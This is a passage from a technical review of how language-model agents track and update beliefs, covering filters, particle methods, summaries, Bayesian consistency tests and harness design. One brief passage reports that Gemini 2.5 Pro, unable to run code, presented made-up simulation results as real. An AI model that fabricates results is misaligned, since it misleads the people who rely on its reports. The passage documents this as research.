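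The tiger problem is a poor test of whether the model chooses well. According to the paper, the engine prompts the model to pick the action with the highest expected immediate reward. This short-sighted rule happens to be optimal in the tiger problem, because opening a door first has a higher expected immediate reward than listening when one side leads by two reports, which is also when the optimal policy opens a door. The rule fails on the network, where the agent loses 0.5 points for scanning and only 0.1 for waiting, so it would never scan if it followed the rule strictly.

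A model may not use the relevant facts it has. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway.

The guarantee also depends on the transition and observation probabilities, which someone has to supply. If they are wrong, the belief will be wrong even if the filter calculates it exactly.

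#### How a filter goes wrong

The code can be wrong too. The earlier version of the engine's algorithm omitted the prediction step, which causes an error in the second round of the tiger problem. Suppose the agent hears "left" twice and opens the right-hand door. The tiger then moves behind a random door, so the prediction step should return the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.50. Without that step, the belief stays at 0.97, and the agent opens the right-hand door again, expecting to gain 6.7 points from an action that now loses 45 on average.

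Chattopadhayay and Halder later removed the prediction step to measure the harm and found none. GPT-4o picked the right door in 23 of 25 rounds without the step and 21 of 25 with it. This is expected, because only a test in which actions change the hidden state can catch the mistake of leaving the step out. Listening does not move the tiger, and each round ended when the agent opened a door. The network test couldn't catch it either, because the simulator was unfinished and no action changed the state of any machine.

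#### A belief the agent can query

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tried exact beliefs on a wider range of tasks, including the household simulator ALFWorld. Its program first gives equal probability to every place where the game can put an object. When the agent searches a place and finds nothing, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the others. The agent can ask the program where an object might be and get back the remaining places, ranked by probability.

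Kumar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three did better with both this belief and a checker that warned them of invalid actions. For the two smaller models, the belief also worked better than a plain memory of what the agent had already seen. Sonnet 4.6 could solve most ALFWorld tasks without help and gained little there, but it gained substantially in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the cells in front of it.

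Part of the benefit came from knowledge that Kumar and colleagues wrote into the prior. In one task the agent had to heat an egg, which was in the garbage can. Without the belief, Sonnet 4.6 used up its steps searching many places, including some where the game never puts eggs. The belief ruled those places out from the start, using a list of possible locations that an agent in a real kitchen would not have.

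### A weighted list of hypotheses

A question such as "what rule produced these numbers?" has too many possible answers to list in advance. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) instead uses GPT-4 to propose hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a description in English and a short Python program that implements it. For the CSV file, one hypothesis might be "semicolons between values, commas inside prices", with code that reads the file that way.

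The weight of a hypothesis $h$ after examples $e_1,\dots,e_T$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(h\mid e_{1:T})\propto p(h)\prod_{t\le T}p(e_t\mid h)$$

The prior $p(h)$ gives shorter descriptions higher probability. To get the likelihood, a computer runs the program on each example. In the number tasks, an example has a likelihood of 0.99 if the program classifies it correctly and 0.01 if not. Piriyakulkij and colleagues later adjusted this error rate to fit human data.

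When a new example arrives, GPT-4 reads the examples so far and the current hypotheses, and proposes revised ones. The program gives each one a weight, then draws a new list at random in proportion to the weights, so strong hypotheses appear several times and weak ones tend to disappear. Each entry on the list is a particle, and the method is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering. Because a revised hypothesis hasn't been scored before, the program has to score it on all the earlier examples. The agent must therefore keep its log of examples, which an exact filter can discard.

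#### What the list forgets

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared the method with people, and one comparison shows its main weakness. In an earlier experiment, people saw examples from an unknown set of numbers and guessed which other numbers belonged to it. Those who saw 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39 tended to conclude that the set was numbers around 30. When 31 came near the end instead, people concluded that the set was multiples of 3 and ignored 31.

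Exact Bayesian updating cannot produce this effect, because the product in the formula is the same in any order. For example, an agent might compare two hypotheses, "numbers from 25 to 35" and "multiples of 3". Ignoring the prior, the odds after 30, 31 and 33 are 99 to 1 in favor of the range, because the range fits all three numbers and the multiples miss 31. After all seven numbers, the range has four misses and the multiples still have one, so the odds are $99^3$, or about 970,000 to 1, in favor of the multiples.

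A short list of particles may lose an unlikely hypothesis before new evidence can raise its weight. At odds of 99 to 1 against, the hypothesis "multiples of 3" has a weight of 0.01. It has about a 50% chance of being kept if the program draws 70 new particles, and an 18% chance if it draws 20. If the hypothesis is dropped, it can return only if GPT-4 proposes it again.

The method reproduced the effect of order on people's guesses. People also stuck more to their first idea when they had to memorize other numbers at the same time, and the method reproduced this when it used 20 particles instead of 70.

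In another comparison, people and the method had to infer 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. With only five proposals at a time, the method predicted which rules people found hard better than a conventional search through as many as 500,000 programs. It gave the closest match to people's learning curves on 70 of the 100 easier rules. In Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of colored shapes to discover a hidden rule, adding computation first made the method more like human players, but adding still more made it less like them.

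These results support the method as a theory of human thought because they show that it resembles how people think. For an agent's belief, that resemblance can also be a drawback, since a coding agent's conclusions shouldn't depend on the order in which it opened the files, as people's can. The results do show that a language model can find good hypotheses in very few attempts.

Designers can reduce the forgetting. The system by Six and colleagues tracks the hidden state with only ten particles. When these explain the latest observation too poorly, it draws new starting states, replays the recorded actions from each, and keeps those that match the recorded observations. Revisions can also make a hypothesis worse, so *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) compares how well the old and new versions explain a batch of data. It always accepts an improvement, and if a revision makes the data half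 as probable, it accepts that revision half the time.

A program is not always available to compute the likelihood. In a test with a shopping assistant, Piriyakulkij and colleagues used a fixed list of products as the hypotheses and asked a language model how well a customer's answer fitted each product. The update is exact given these likelihoods, but the likelihoods are the model's own judgments.

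### A summary in words

A text summary can hold any kind of information, and nobody has to define the states first. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach with an agent that calls the language model twice per step. The first call reads the old summary, the last action and the new observation, and writes a new summary. The second call reads only the new summary and chooses an action.

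Lidayan and colleagues compared this with keeping the full history on five tasks, including Wordle, Twenty Questions and customer service.

| Model | Length of summary at step 20, relative to the history | Largest drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 17% |

The summaries saved space but often reduced success substantially. Some of this loss came from omissions and some from faulty reasoning, as when a model wrongly concluded that a secret code couldn't contain repeated characters. The models also recorded events that had never happened. Such an error passes from one summary to the next, and the agent no longer has the original observations to check it against. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided some of these losses by compressing less. In Twenty Questions it copied out every answer, and its summary ended up longer than the history.

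Lidayan and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-7B's play in a game of guessing a three-character code by rewarding it during training for each summary that listed exactly the characters still possible at each position. The trained agent averaged 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 when they rewarded only the outcome and 9.7 for an agent trained with the full history. But this reward requires a program that can compute the correct belief, and such a program could have stored the belief in place of the summaries. On a collaborative coding task, where no such program existed, they rewarded summaries from which the model could reconstruct the latest observation. The agent then passed 47.9% of the tests, compared with 45.5% without this reward and 51.9% with the full history.

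#### What is lost when probabilities become prose

After the failed attempt with commas, the coding agent might write "Not comma-separated. Probably semicolons." This is a fair description of a belief of 0.10, 0.63 and 0.27. The agent then prints the first line, which suggests a comma. As before, this observation has probability 0.90 if the file uses commas and 0.05 otherwise. If the two observations are independent given the delimiter, they cancel exactly, and the belief goes back to 0.67, 0.23 and 0.10, with commas again the best guess.

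An agent that has only the two sentences can't calculate this answer, because its notes no longer include the remaining 10% probability for commas or the odds between semicolons and tabs. If it accepts "not comma-separated" as certain, it will treat the commas in the first line as part of a heading and load the file with semicolons, a choice that has a 23% chance of being right.

The loss is smaller when observations are reliable. Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that objects were more likely to be in some places than in others, then gave the agent a randomly ordered list of the possible places without probabilities. This agent eventually solved about as many tasks as one with the full belief, but took longer. The agent can rule out a drawer once it has searched it, so a list of unsearched places loses only their ranking. In the tiger problem, no report ever rules out either door,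 so a list of remaining possibilities would always contain both.

In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave out probabilities. Their agent stores the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available and a few selected observations. They state that this record is not a probabilistic estimate of the hidden state. Recording failed attempts still gives some of the benefit of such an estimate, because it stops the agent from searching the same drawer twice.

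In February 2026, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments. ATLAS, an earlier method trained on the same set of recorded runs, completed 65.4%. But most of this gain may come from better training examples. In a separate test on ALFWorld with Llama-3.2-1B, an agent that read the full history succeeded 48.5% of the time. This rose to 84.5% when Jiang and colleagues replaced the unhelpful actions in its training data with useful ones. Switching from the full history to PABU's store raised it to 90.0% and halved the text the model had to read.

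#### Putting numbers back into the text

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, attach a number to each sentence. After a service fails to respond, their agent can store both "the service is down" and "the service is limiting requests", and so has a reason to try again later. A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports a conclusion with score $p$, the score becomes

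$$p'=\min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\;0.99\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the language model's own rating of how strong the support is. This formula is known as noisy-OR. If the observation supports a rival conclusion instead, the score drops to 0.25.

These scores do not behave like probabilities. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left three times and then once on the right, and the model rates each report at 0.85. The score for "left" climbs from 0.85 to 0.98 and then to the cap of 0.99. After the fourth report, the system archives the old score, lowers "left" to 0.25 and adds "right" at 0.85. One contrary report has outweighed three others, although the correct probability of "left" is 0.97. Liao and colleagues call the numbers confidence scores and say that they are not calibrated.

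The scores may still be useful. On questions about long conversations, the true conclusion eventually had the highest score in 87.68% of cases. In ALFWorld, an agent using Qwen3-Next-80B succeeded 59.9% of the time with this memory, 54.0% with the best rival memory and 22.4% with none. Success fell to 51.8% when Liao and colleagues removed the retrieval step that shows the agent the competing conclusions and their scores, and to 28.7% when they instead stored a single conclusion for each fact. The drop to 28.7% exaggerates the value of the scores, because the agent succeeded almost twice as often with the best rival memory, which also stores plain conclusions.

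*Agent-BRACE* (May 2026) stores the agent's belief in words instead of numbers. One model writes short claims about the environment and labels each on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second model uses them to choose actions. After training, a pair of Qwen3-4B models solved 79.3% of text-adventure tasks on average, compared with 74.0% for Qwen3-4B trained to choose actions directly and 62.7% for PABU. The labels became more accurate as each game went on.

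Scoring each claim separately ignores that some claims exclude one another. Suppose an agent stores "the delimiter is a semicolon" at 0.63 and "the delimiter is a tab" at 0.27. If it treats these claims as independent, it assigns a 17% chance to both being true and a 27% chance to neither being true. The correct figures are 0% and 10%. The agent can avoid this error by storing a single entry for the delimiter, with probabilities for semicolon, tab and "other" that sum to 1.

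## How accurately language models update beliefs on their own

An agent without a separate belief store relies on the language model to work out from the transcript how likely each hypothesis is. Since 2021, researchers have disputed how well models do this. Early work looked at how a model predicts the next item in a series of examples. In more recent work, researchers ask models for probabilities and compare the answers with those of a Bayesian oracle, a program that computes the correct belief.

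### Early theory and the martingale test

Through in-context learning, a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, if a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that such a model is updating a belief, although nobody trained it to do so.

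In their theory, every training document comes from a hidden concept $\theta$, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. To predict the next word well, the model must infer which concept produced the text so far. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

The last factor is a belief about the concept. With $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. The proof is difficult mainly because prompts differ from training text, since a real biography doesn't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become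 optimal if each example gives more information for distinguishing the concepts than this mismatch obscures.

The proof assumes that the model reproduces its training distribution exactly and that the training data includes the right concept. Small networks trained on artificial data with this structure learned from examples in the prompt, but their accuracy depended on the order of the examples, as it does in large models. The theory therefore describes an ideal next-word predictor and does not establish whether real models behave like one.

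In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested real models without needing to know their priors. The untried search tool described earlier has an expected success rate of 1/2, which would rise to 2/3 after a success and fall to 1/3 after a failure. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 1/2, and the agent can't learn anything about the tool by imagining a search.

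The general form of this rule is the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k\ge1$$

If a Bayesian agent regards the order of the data as irrelevant, then after $n$ observations its prediction for the next one must equal its prediction for any later one, averaged over the possible observations in between. Both predictions equal $\int p(z\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid z_{1:n})\,d\theta$, which does not depend on how far ahead the predicted observation is.

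Falck and colleagues give the example of a company that has drug trial results for 50 of 100 patients. The company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 results and uses the completed data to decide whether to continue the trial. If the model violates the martingale property, its forecast can depend on which missing patient it fills in first, and it treats its own guesses as evidence.

The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simulated data. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed on two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. On a text version with patients and symptoms, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference. The largest GPT-3 did better on the coins than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, possibly because the later models had extra training to follow instructions.

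Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. But *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule on biased coins, and that most of their errors came from bad priors. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. It received no new information, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five independently drawn answers at the start removed most of the drift, and so did fine-tuning with a penalty for drift. Settling is necessary for coherence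 but does not prove it, as Kim and colleagues note, and a settled belief can also be wrong.

### Dutch books

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) is the most direct test of the premise that models update badly. It first checks whether the numbers a model states could be valid probabilities.

Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. It should be willing to pay 0.60 and 0.50 for two tickets that each pay 1 if the corresponding outcome occurs. It pays 1.10 in total and gets back 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the agent's probabilities violate the axioms of probability.

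Filbry and colleagues wrote 30 sets of related forecasting questions, ten for each of three rules. The examples below show Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers when they asked it each question in a separate conversation.

| Rule | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? Will it not? | 35%, 88% |
| A stricter condition is never more likely | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? At least 75%? | 60%, 80% |
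| Rewording changes nothing | Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? Will its death toll reach four figures? | 3%, 10% |

When related questions were asked in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B broke most of the rules in more than half of the cases. When they were all in one conversation, the rate dropped to 10% for Gemini and one case in 30 for Gemma.

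Some of the inconsistency across conversations may be noise. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so the same question could have received two different numbers, and any deviation, however small, counted as a violation. The single-conversation test is also easier, because a model with its earlier answer of 35% in context only has to subtract it from 100. That test shows that the model can keep its numbers consistent when the earlier ones are in context. A designer who collects probabilities through separate calls can't rely on this and needs a program to reconcile them.

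### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two games. In each round, the agent picks a question or an experiment, sees the result and states new probabilities. They measured the distance from an oracle that had seen the same evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_\theta p_{\text{oracle}}(\theta)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{model}}(\theta)}$$

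The divergence between the model's beliefs and the oracle's is zero when they match perfectly and becomes very large when the model rules out a hypothesis to which the oracle still gives some probability. A second measure compares the probability the model gave the true answer with the probability given by an oracle that chose its own experiments.

ProteinWorld is a set of invented worlds. In the main tests, each world had eight fictional proteins, eight hidden attributes and six experiments. The names and numbers are new in every world, so the model can't have memorized them. The prompt gives the prior distribution of every attribute for every protein and explains how each experiment depends on the attributes, so the agent has a complete observation model and only has to apply it. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly.

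In Twenty Questions, the agent has to identify an animal. Nobody knows the exact probability that "Does it swim?" gets a yes for each animal, so the oracle uses the model's own judgments. Suppose the model thinks the two answers so far had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 if the animal is an otter, and 0.9 and 0.4 if it is a beaver. The products are 0.72 and 0.36, so the model should consider the otter twice as likely as the beaver. The divergence therefore measures whether the model's belief is consistent with its own judgments, and a model with false judgments about animals could still get a perfect score.

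#### Without reasoning

Five models answered without reasoning first: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Within a few observations, the beliefs of all five were far from the oracle's. In both games, the probability they put on the true answer fell at least 30 percentage points short of the oracle's. Some of the weaker models almost never identified the right answer by the end of Twenty Questions.

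An example with four proteins shows how the better models went wrong. With equal priors and one measurement, the correct probabilities were 0.967 for a protein named Xylocorein and 0.033 for one named Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357. It correctly ranked Xylocorein first and ruled out the other two proteins, but it gave Nebulase about ten times the correct probability.

#### With reasoning and code

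With reasoning switched on, the same model calculated the likelihoods step by step (about 0.354 for Xylocorein), applied Bayes' rule and got posterior probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. Across the simple worlds, all three models that could reason came close to the correct belief, and Gemma 4 31B matched the oracle throughout. The remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or running out of reasoning budget. Models also wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers.

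In Twenty Questions, reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Part of the improvement may come from the measurement method, because Filbry and colleagues read the non-reasoning models' beliefs from the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No" but asked the reasoning models to state a number. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) also found that reasoning made models weigh evidence more as people do, although models and people still gathered evidence differently.

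The hard version of ProteinWorld has noisy experiments and attributes that depend on one another. The likelihoods have no exact formula, so even the oracle estimates them by simulation. The table shows one case with four proteins and two experiments. Its last column gives the KL divergence calculated from these figures, with zeros replaced by one in a million, as in the original scoring.

| Who computed the belief | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | KL divergence |
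|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning and Python | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 | About 0 |
| Oracle | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 | 0 |

When limited to reasoning, Gemini set the problem up correctly and recognized that it needed a simulation but had no means of running one. It then reported made-up simulation results. When the instructions ruled out simulation, it reasoned from each protein's average attributes and eliminated two proteins that together had 42% of the true probability, which no later evidence could have reversed. Gemma 4 31B went straight to a rough calculation without claiming to have run a simulation.

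Given a Python environment, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein. Its beliefs and its success at identifying proteins matched the oracle's over the hard worlds as a whole. This is the strongest result in the study, but it covers only 40 runs of six experiments each.

### When the likelihoods are the model's own

In most tasks, unlike ProteinWorld, the agent has to estimate the likelihoods itself before it can update on them.

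Chen, Jörke and colleagues (May 2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far a model's updates depart from Bayes' rule, a quantity they call the information processing gap. Some ways of giving models the evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to trigger a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

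Suppose three tests fail after a coding agent edits a file, and the agent judges that each failure favors "my edit caused this" by 9 to 1. If it starts from even odds and treats the failures as independent, the odds become $9^3$, or 729 to 1. But if all three tests rely on the same setup script, the failures count as one piece of evidence, and the right odds are 9 to 1. An agent that responds too weakly to each failure would end up closer to those odds than one that multiplies all three ratios.

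However, rules of thumb are not a safe alternative. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found that models' beliefs were often less accurate after seeing extra information than before. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models, one of them a version of Claude, consistently stated lower final probabilities than their own priors and likelihoods implied. A departure from Bayes' rule helps only if it happens to offset an error in the likelihoods.

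### Longer interactions

Agents receive evidence over many turns. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, followed the beliefs of seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and predicted the next flip each time. If heads and tails biases are equally plausible at the start, the correct probability of heads after $t$ flips with $n_h$ heads is

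$$\frac{1+n_h}{2+t}$$

After 15 heads in 20 flips, for instance, a uniform prior gives a Bayesian estimate of 0.73 for the probability of heads. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models stayed too close to 0.5, and those of the larger models often went too far toward 0 or 1. The wording of the task may explain some of the overshoot. If a model is asked to predict a flip and heads is more likely, putting nearly all the probability on "heads" is reasonable because it is the best single guess.

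In a second task, the models received 50 movie ratings and had to infer which of four types of user had given them, then predict that user's rating of another movie. Larger models identified the user type better, but their predictions did not reliably improve. The Bayesian reference had an unfair advantage because it had the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the models had only the averages. Still, a similar gap appeared in medical triage, where models inferred a patient's communication style but rated moderately urgent cases too close to the extremes.

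Taking part in the conversation also biased the models. When judging social conflicts, models that talked with the person telling the story sided with that person more than models that only read the same facts. An agent that questions its user to learn about a problem could develop the same bias.

#### Strategic games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in May 2026. The models played repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player hides that they don't know the secret word. In each game, the hidden variable was a fact about another player, such as their strategy or card.

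Sobotka and colleagues measured beliefs by asking the model directly and by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to read the hidden variable from the model's internal activations. The probe was more accurate than the model's stated belief in four of five comparisons. Models therefore held usable information that their answers did not reflect, so a test that relies on stated probabilities can underrate them.

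To grade the updates, they used a coherence coefficient from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, which had found larger pre-trained models to be more coherent. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another type 40%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds of the first type should double. In general, an action $a_t$ should change the log-odds between types $z$ and $z'$ by

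$$\log\frac{\pi_z(a_t)}{\pi_{z'}(a_t)}$$

where $\pi_z$ gives the probability of each action for type $z$. The coefficient is the correlation between these correct changes and the changes in the model's belief.

For beliefs read by the probe, the coefficient fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated games and by turn 3 of the other two. In the repeated games, Llama's updates were about the right size at first and later too small.

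Some of this decline may be harmless. In log-odds, going from 97% to 99% certain takes as large an update as going from 50% to 75%, but it rarely changes a decision. The decline seems less likely to be harmless in the poker and word games, where it began after so few turns. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, also found weak updating in two-player poker. Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about the opponent's hand stayed closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the opponent's betting implied, though the difference was small.

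In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to the belief that the probe read out, so poor beliefs were not the main reason for its poor play.

### The dispute over external harnesses

A harness is the program around a language model that calls it, stores information and carries out its actions. The question is how much of the belief update the harness should do. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the layer that coordinates models and tools should keep and update explicit beliefs, whether or not the models are Bayesian. Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine goes further and leaves the language model only the choice of action.

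Filbry and colleagues argue that the strictest harnesses may no longer be necessary. They rebuilt BED-LLM, a system in which a language model generates hypotheses and questions and estimates how likely each answer is under each hypothesis. A separate program then uses these estimates to compute beliefs and expected information gains. They compared this system with a single prompt to a reasoning model on Twenty Questions. The prompt worked as well as BED-LLM, and sometimes better, with the three reasoning models from their main tests.

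A tie with BED-LLM in this comparison doesn't show that a model can match a good external filter. The prompt told the model to list up to ten animals, propose up to ten questions and estimate the expected information gain of each question, so it contained much of BED-LLM's procedure. BED-LLM also treats all the remaining animals as equally likely, which an exact filter would not do.

The evidence for harnesses also has a weakness. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the beliefs from the probe into the prompt, the models' actions changed a great deal, but their payoffs did not consistently improve.

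Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks, including their length. In ProteinWorld, the agent saw at most six results, and every prompt repeated all of them, so the model could start again from the prior each time without carrying over earlier mistakes. In the strategic games, updating got worse even though the prompts also repeated the full history. But the prompt in the repeated games required a single-letter reply, which left no room for written reasoning. The decline may therefore be milder in models that reason, though even with reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent only for up to ten questions.

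In longer tasks, the history may no longer fit in the prompt, so the agent needs another way to store its belief. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a system that keeps audited records of requirements, files and facts so that the agent does not lose verified progress. According to *LAMB* (2026), a written summary of fixed size has to repeat the shared evidence for each hypothesis, so it has to leave out either findings or hypotheses. *LAMB* instead stores the hypotheses as learned vectors on top of one shared record.

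Tools matter just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on the hard worlds without Python and matched the oracle with it. This result supports both using an external filter and letting the model update its own beliefs, because Gemini's program does the same job as an external filter, but Gemini wrote it for the task at hand instead of relying on a designer to write it in advance. For a task that recurs thousands of times, a tested program uses less compute and is easier to check than a model that derives the update anew at each step.

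The last difference is whether the observation model is known. If it is, as in ProteinWorld or the tiger problem, an external filter is exact and a reasoning model with code can come close. If it isn't, the filter has to take its likelihoods from the language model, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that exact updating on those likelihoods can do worse than the model's own judgment. A harness can still keep the probabilities consistent and record what the agent has seen, but it needs data on past outcomes to correct the likelihoods.

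Filbry and colleagues suggest keeping the harness to carry an explicit belief from one conversation to the next, while the model does the updating with reasoning and code. People could then inspect the agent's current belief, and the model would have its earlier probabilities in view, the condition in which Gemini and Gemma rarely contradicted themselves.

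## Errors that arise when the transcript serves as the belief

An agent without an explicit belief has only its transcript to work from. The transcript mixes tool outputs, which are evidence about the environment, with the model's own guesses and repeats of earlier outputs, which add no evidence. A model could apply Bayes' rule correctly to every line and still reach the wrong belief, because it would be counting guesses and repeats as new evidence.

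### Taking one's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the error with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens a box. A model learns to predict such games from records that show the choice and the result, but not what the expert knew. The expert in the paper is always right, but here we assume the expert picks the right box 90% of the time.

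As a spectator, the model does well. When it sees the expert open the left box, it raises its belief in "left" from 0.5 to 0.9, because the choice reflects the expert's knowledge. Now the model has to play. It knows nothing about the boxes, so it picks "left" at random, and the choice goes into the log. If it then treats this choice like one of the expert's, it gets

$$P(\text{left}\mid a=\text{left})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=0.9$$

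The correct belief is still 0.5. If the model had happened to pick the right-hand box, it would have given that box the same high probability. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

The fix is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler. A running sprinkler is evidence about the season, because people water their lawns more at some times of year. But someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season by doing so.

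In the box game, let $\theta$ be the position of the prize, $a$ the choice and $o$ the result. The expert's games have the joint probability $P(\theta)P(a\mid\theta)P(o\mid\theta,a)$. An intervention, written $do(a)$, replaces the expert's rule $P(a\mid\theta)$ with the agent's own rule $Q(a)$, which can't depend on $\theta$ because the agent doesn't know it. Before rescaling, the belief is then

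$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,Q(a)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The factor $Q(a)$ drops out because it is the same for every $\theta$. Before the box opens there is no observation $o$, so the belief stays at 0.5. The agent learns from the effects of its action, not from having chosen it. The POMDP update already works this way, because the action enters only through the transition and observation models. An agent that keeps its belief in a separate program therefore avoids the error, as long as the program doesn't count the agent's choices as observations.

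Opening the box would correct the mistake at once, but noisy feedback may not. Ortega and colleagues also tested a bandit problem with five options. The best one pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert picks the best with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. When a deluded agent chooses an option, it multiplies the odds that the option is better than any given rival by 6, while a failure only divides them by 3. One failed try therefore raises its belief in that option from 0.20 to 0.33, when it should lower it to 0.08. In two of three sample runs, the deluded agent settled on a wrong option. With the correction, the agent ended up mostly choosing the best option in all three runs. The corrected agent explores through posterior sampling, which is not necessarily Bayes-optimal.

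Language models are trained on text by people who knew things that the text leaves out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named an author had usually seen the paper, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence and assign "Maxwell" a higher probability. A coding agent that guesses a file's delimiter runs the same risk, because engineers who specify a semicolon have usually looked at the file.

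#### When the error disappears

The delusion does not arise if the people who produced the training data acted only on information that the agent also sees, because their choices then reveal nothing hidden. The error is also small when observations are very informative. For example, once the coding agent has loaded a clean table, its earlier guess about the delimiter hardly matters. Douglas and colleagues point out that a larger model or more recordings of experts won't correct the error, because the model's predictions about the experts are already correct.

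Different training can reduce these errors. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then showing it what an expert who knows the hidden variable would have done at that point. The expert must be available during training, because the rest of a fixed recording no longer applies once the model departs from it. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes agents that alternate between updating a belief about the hidden variable and acting on that belief.

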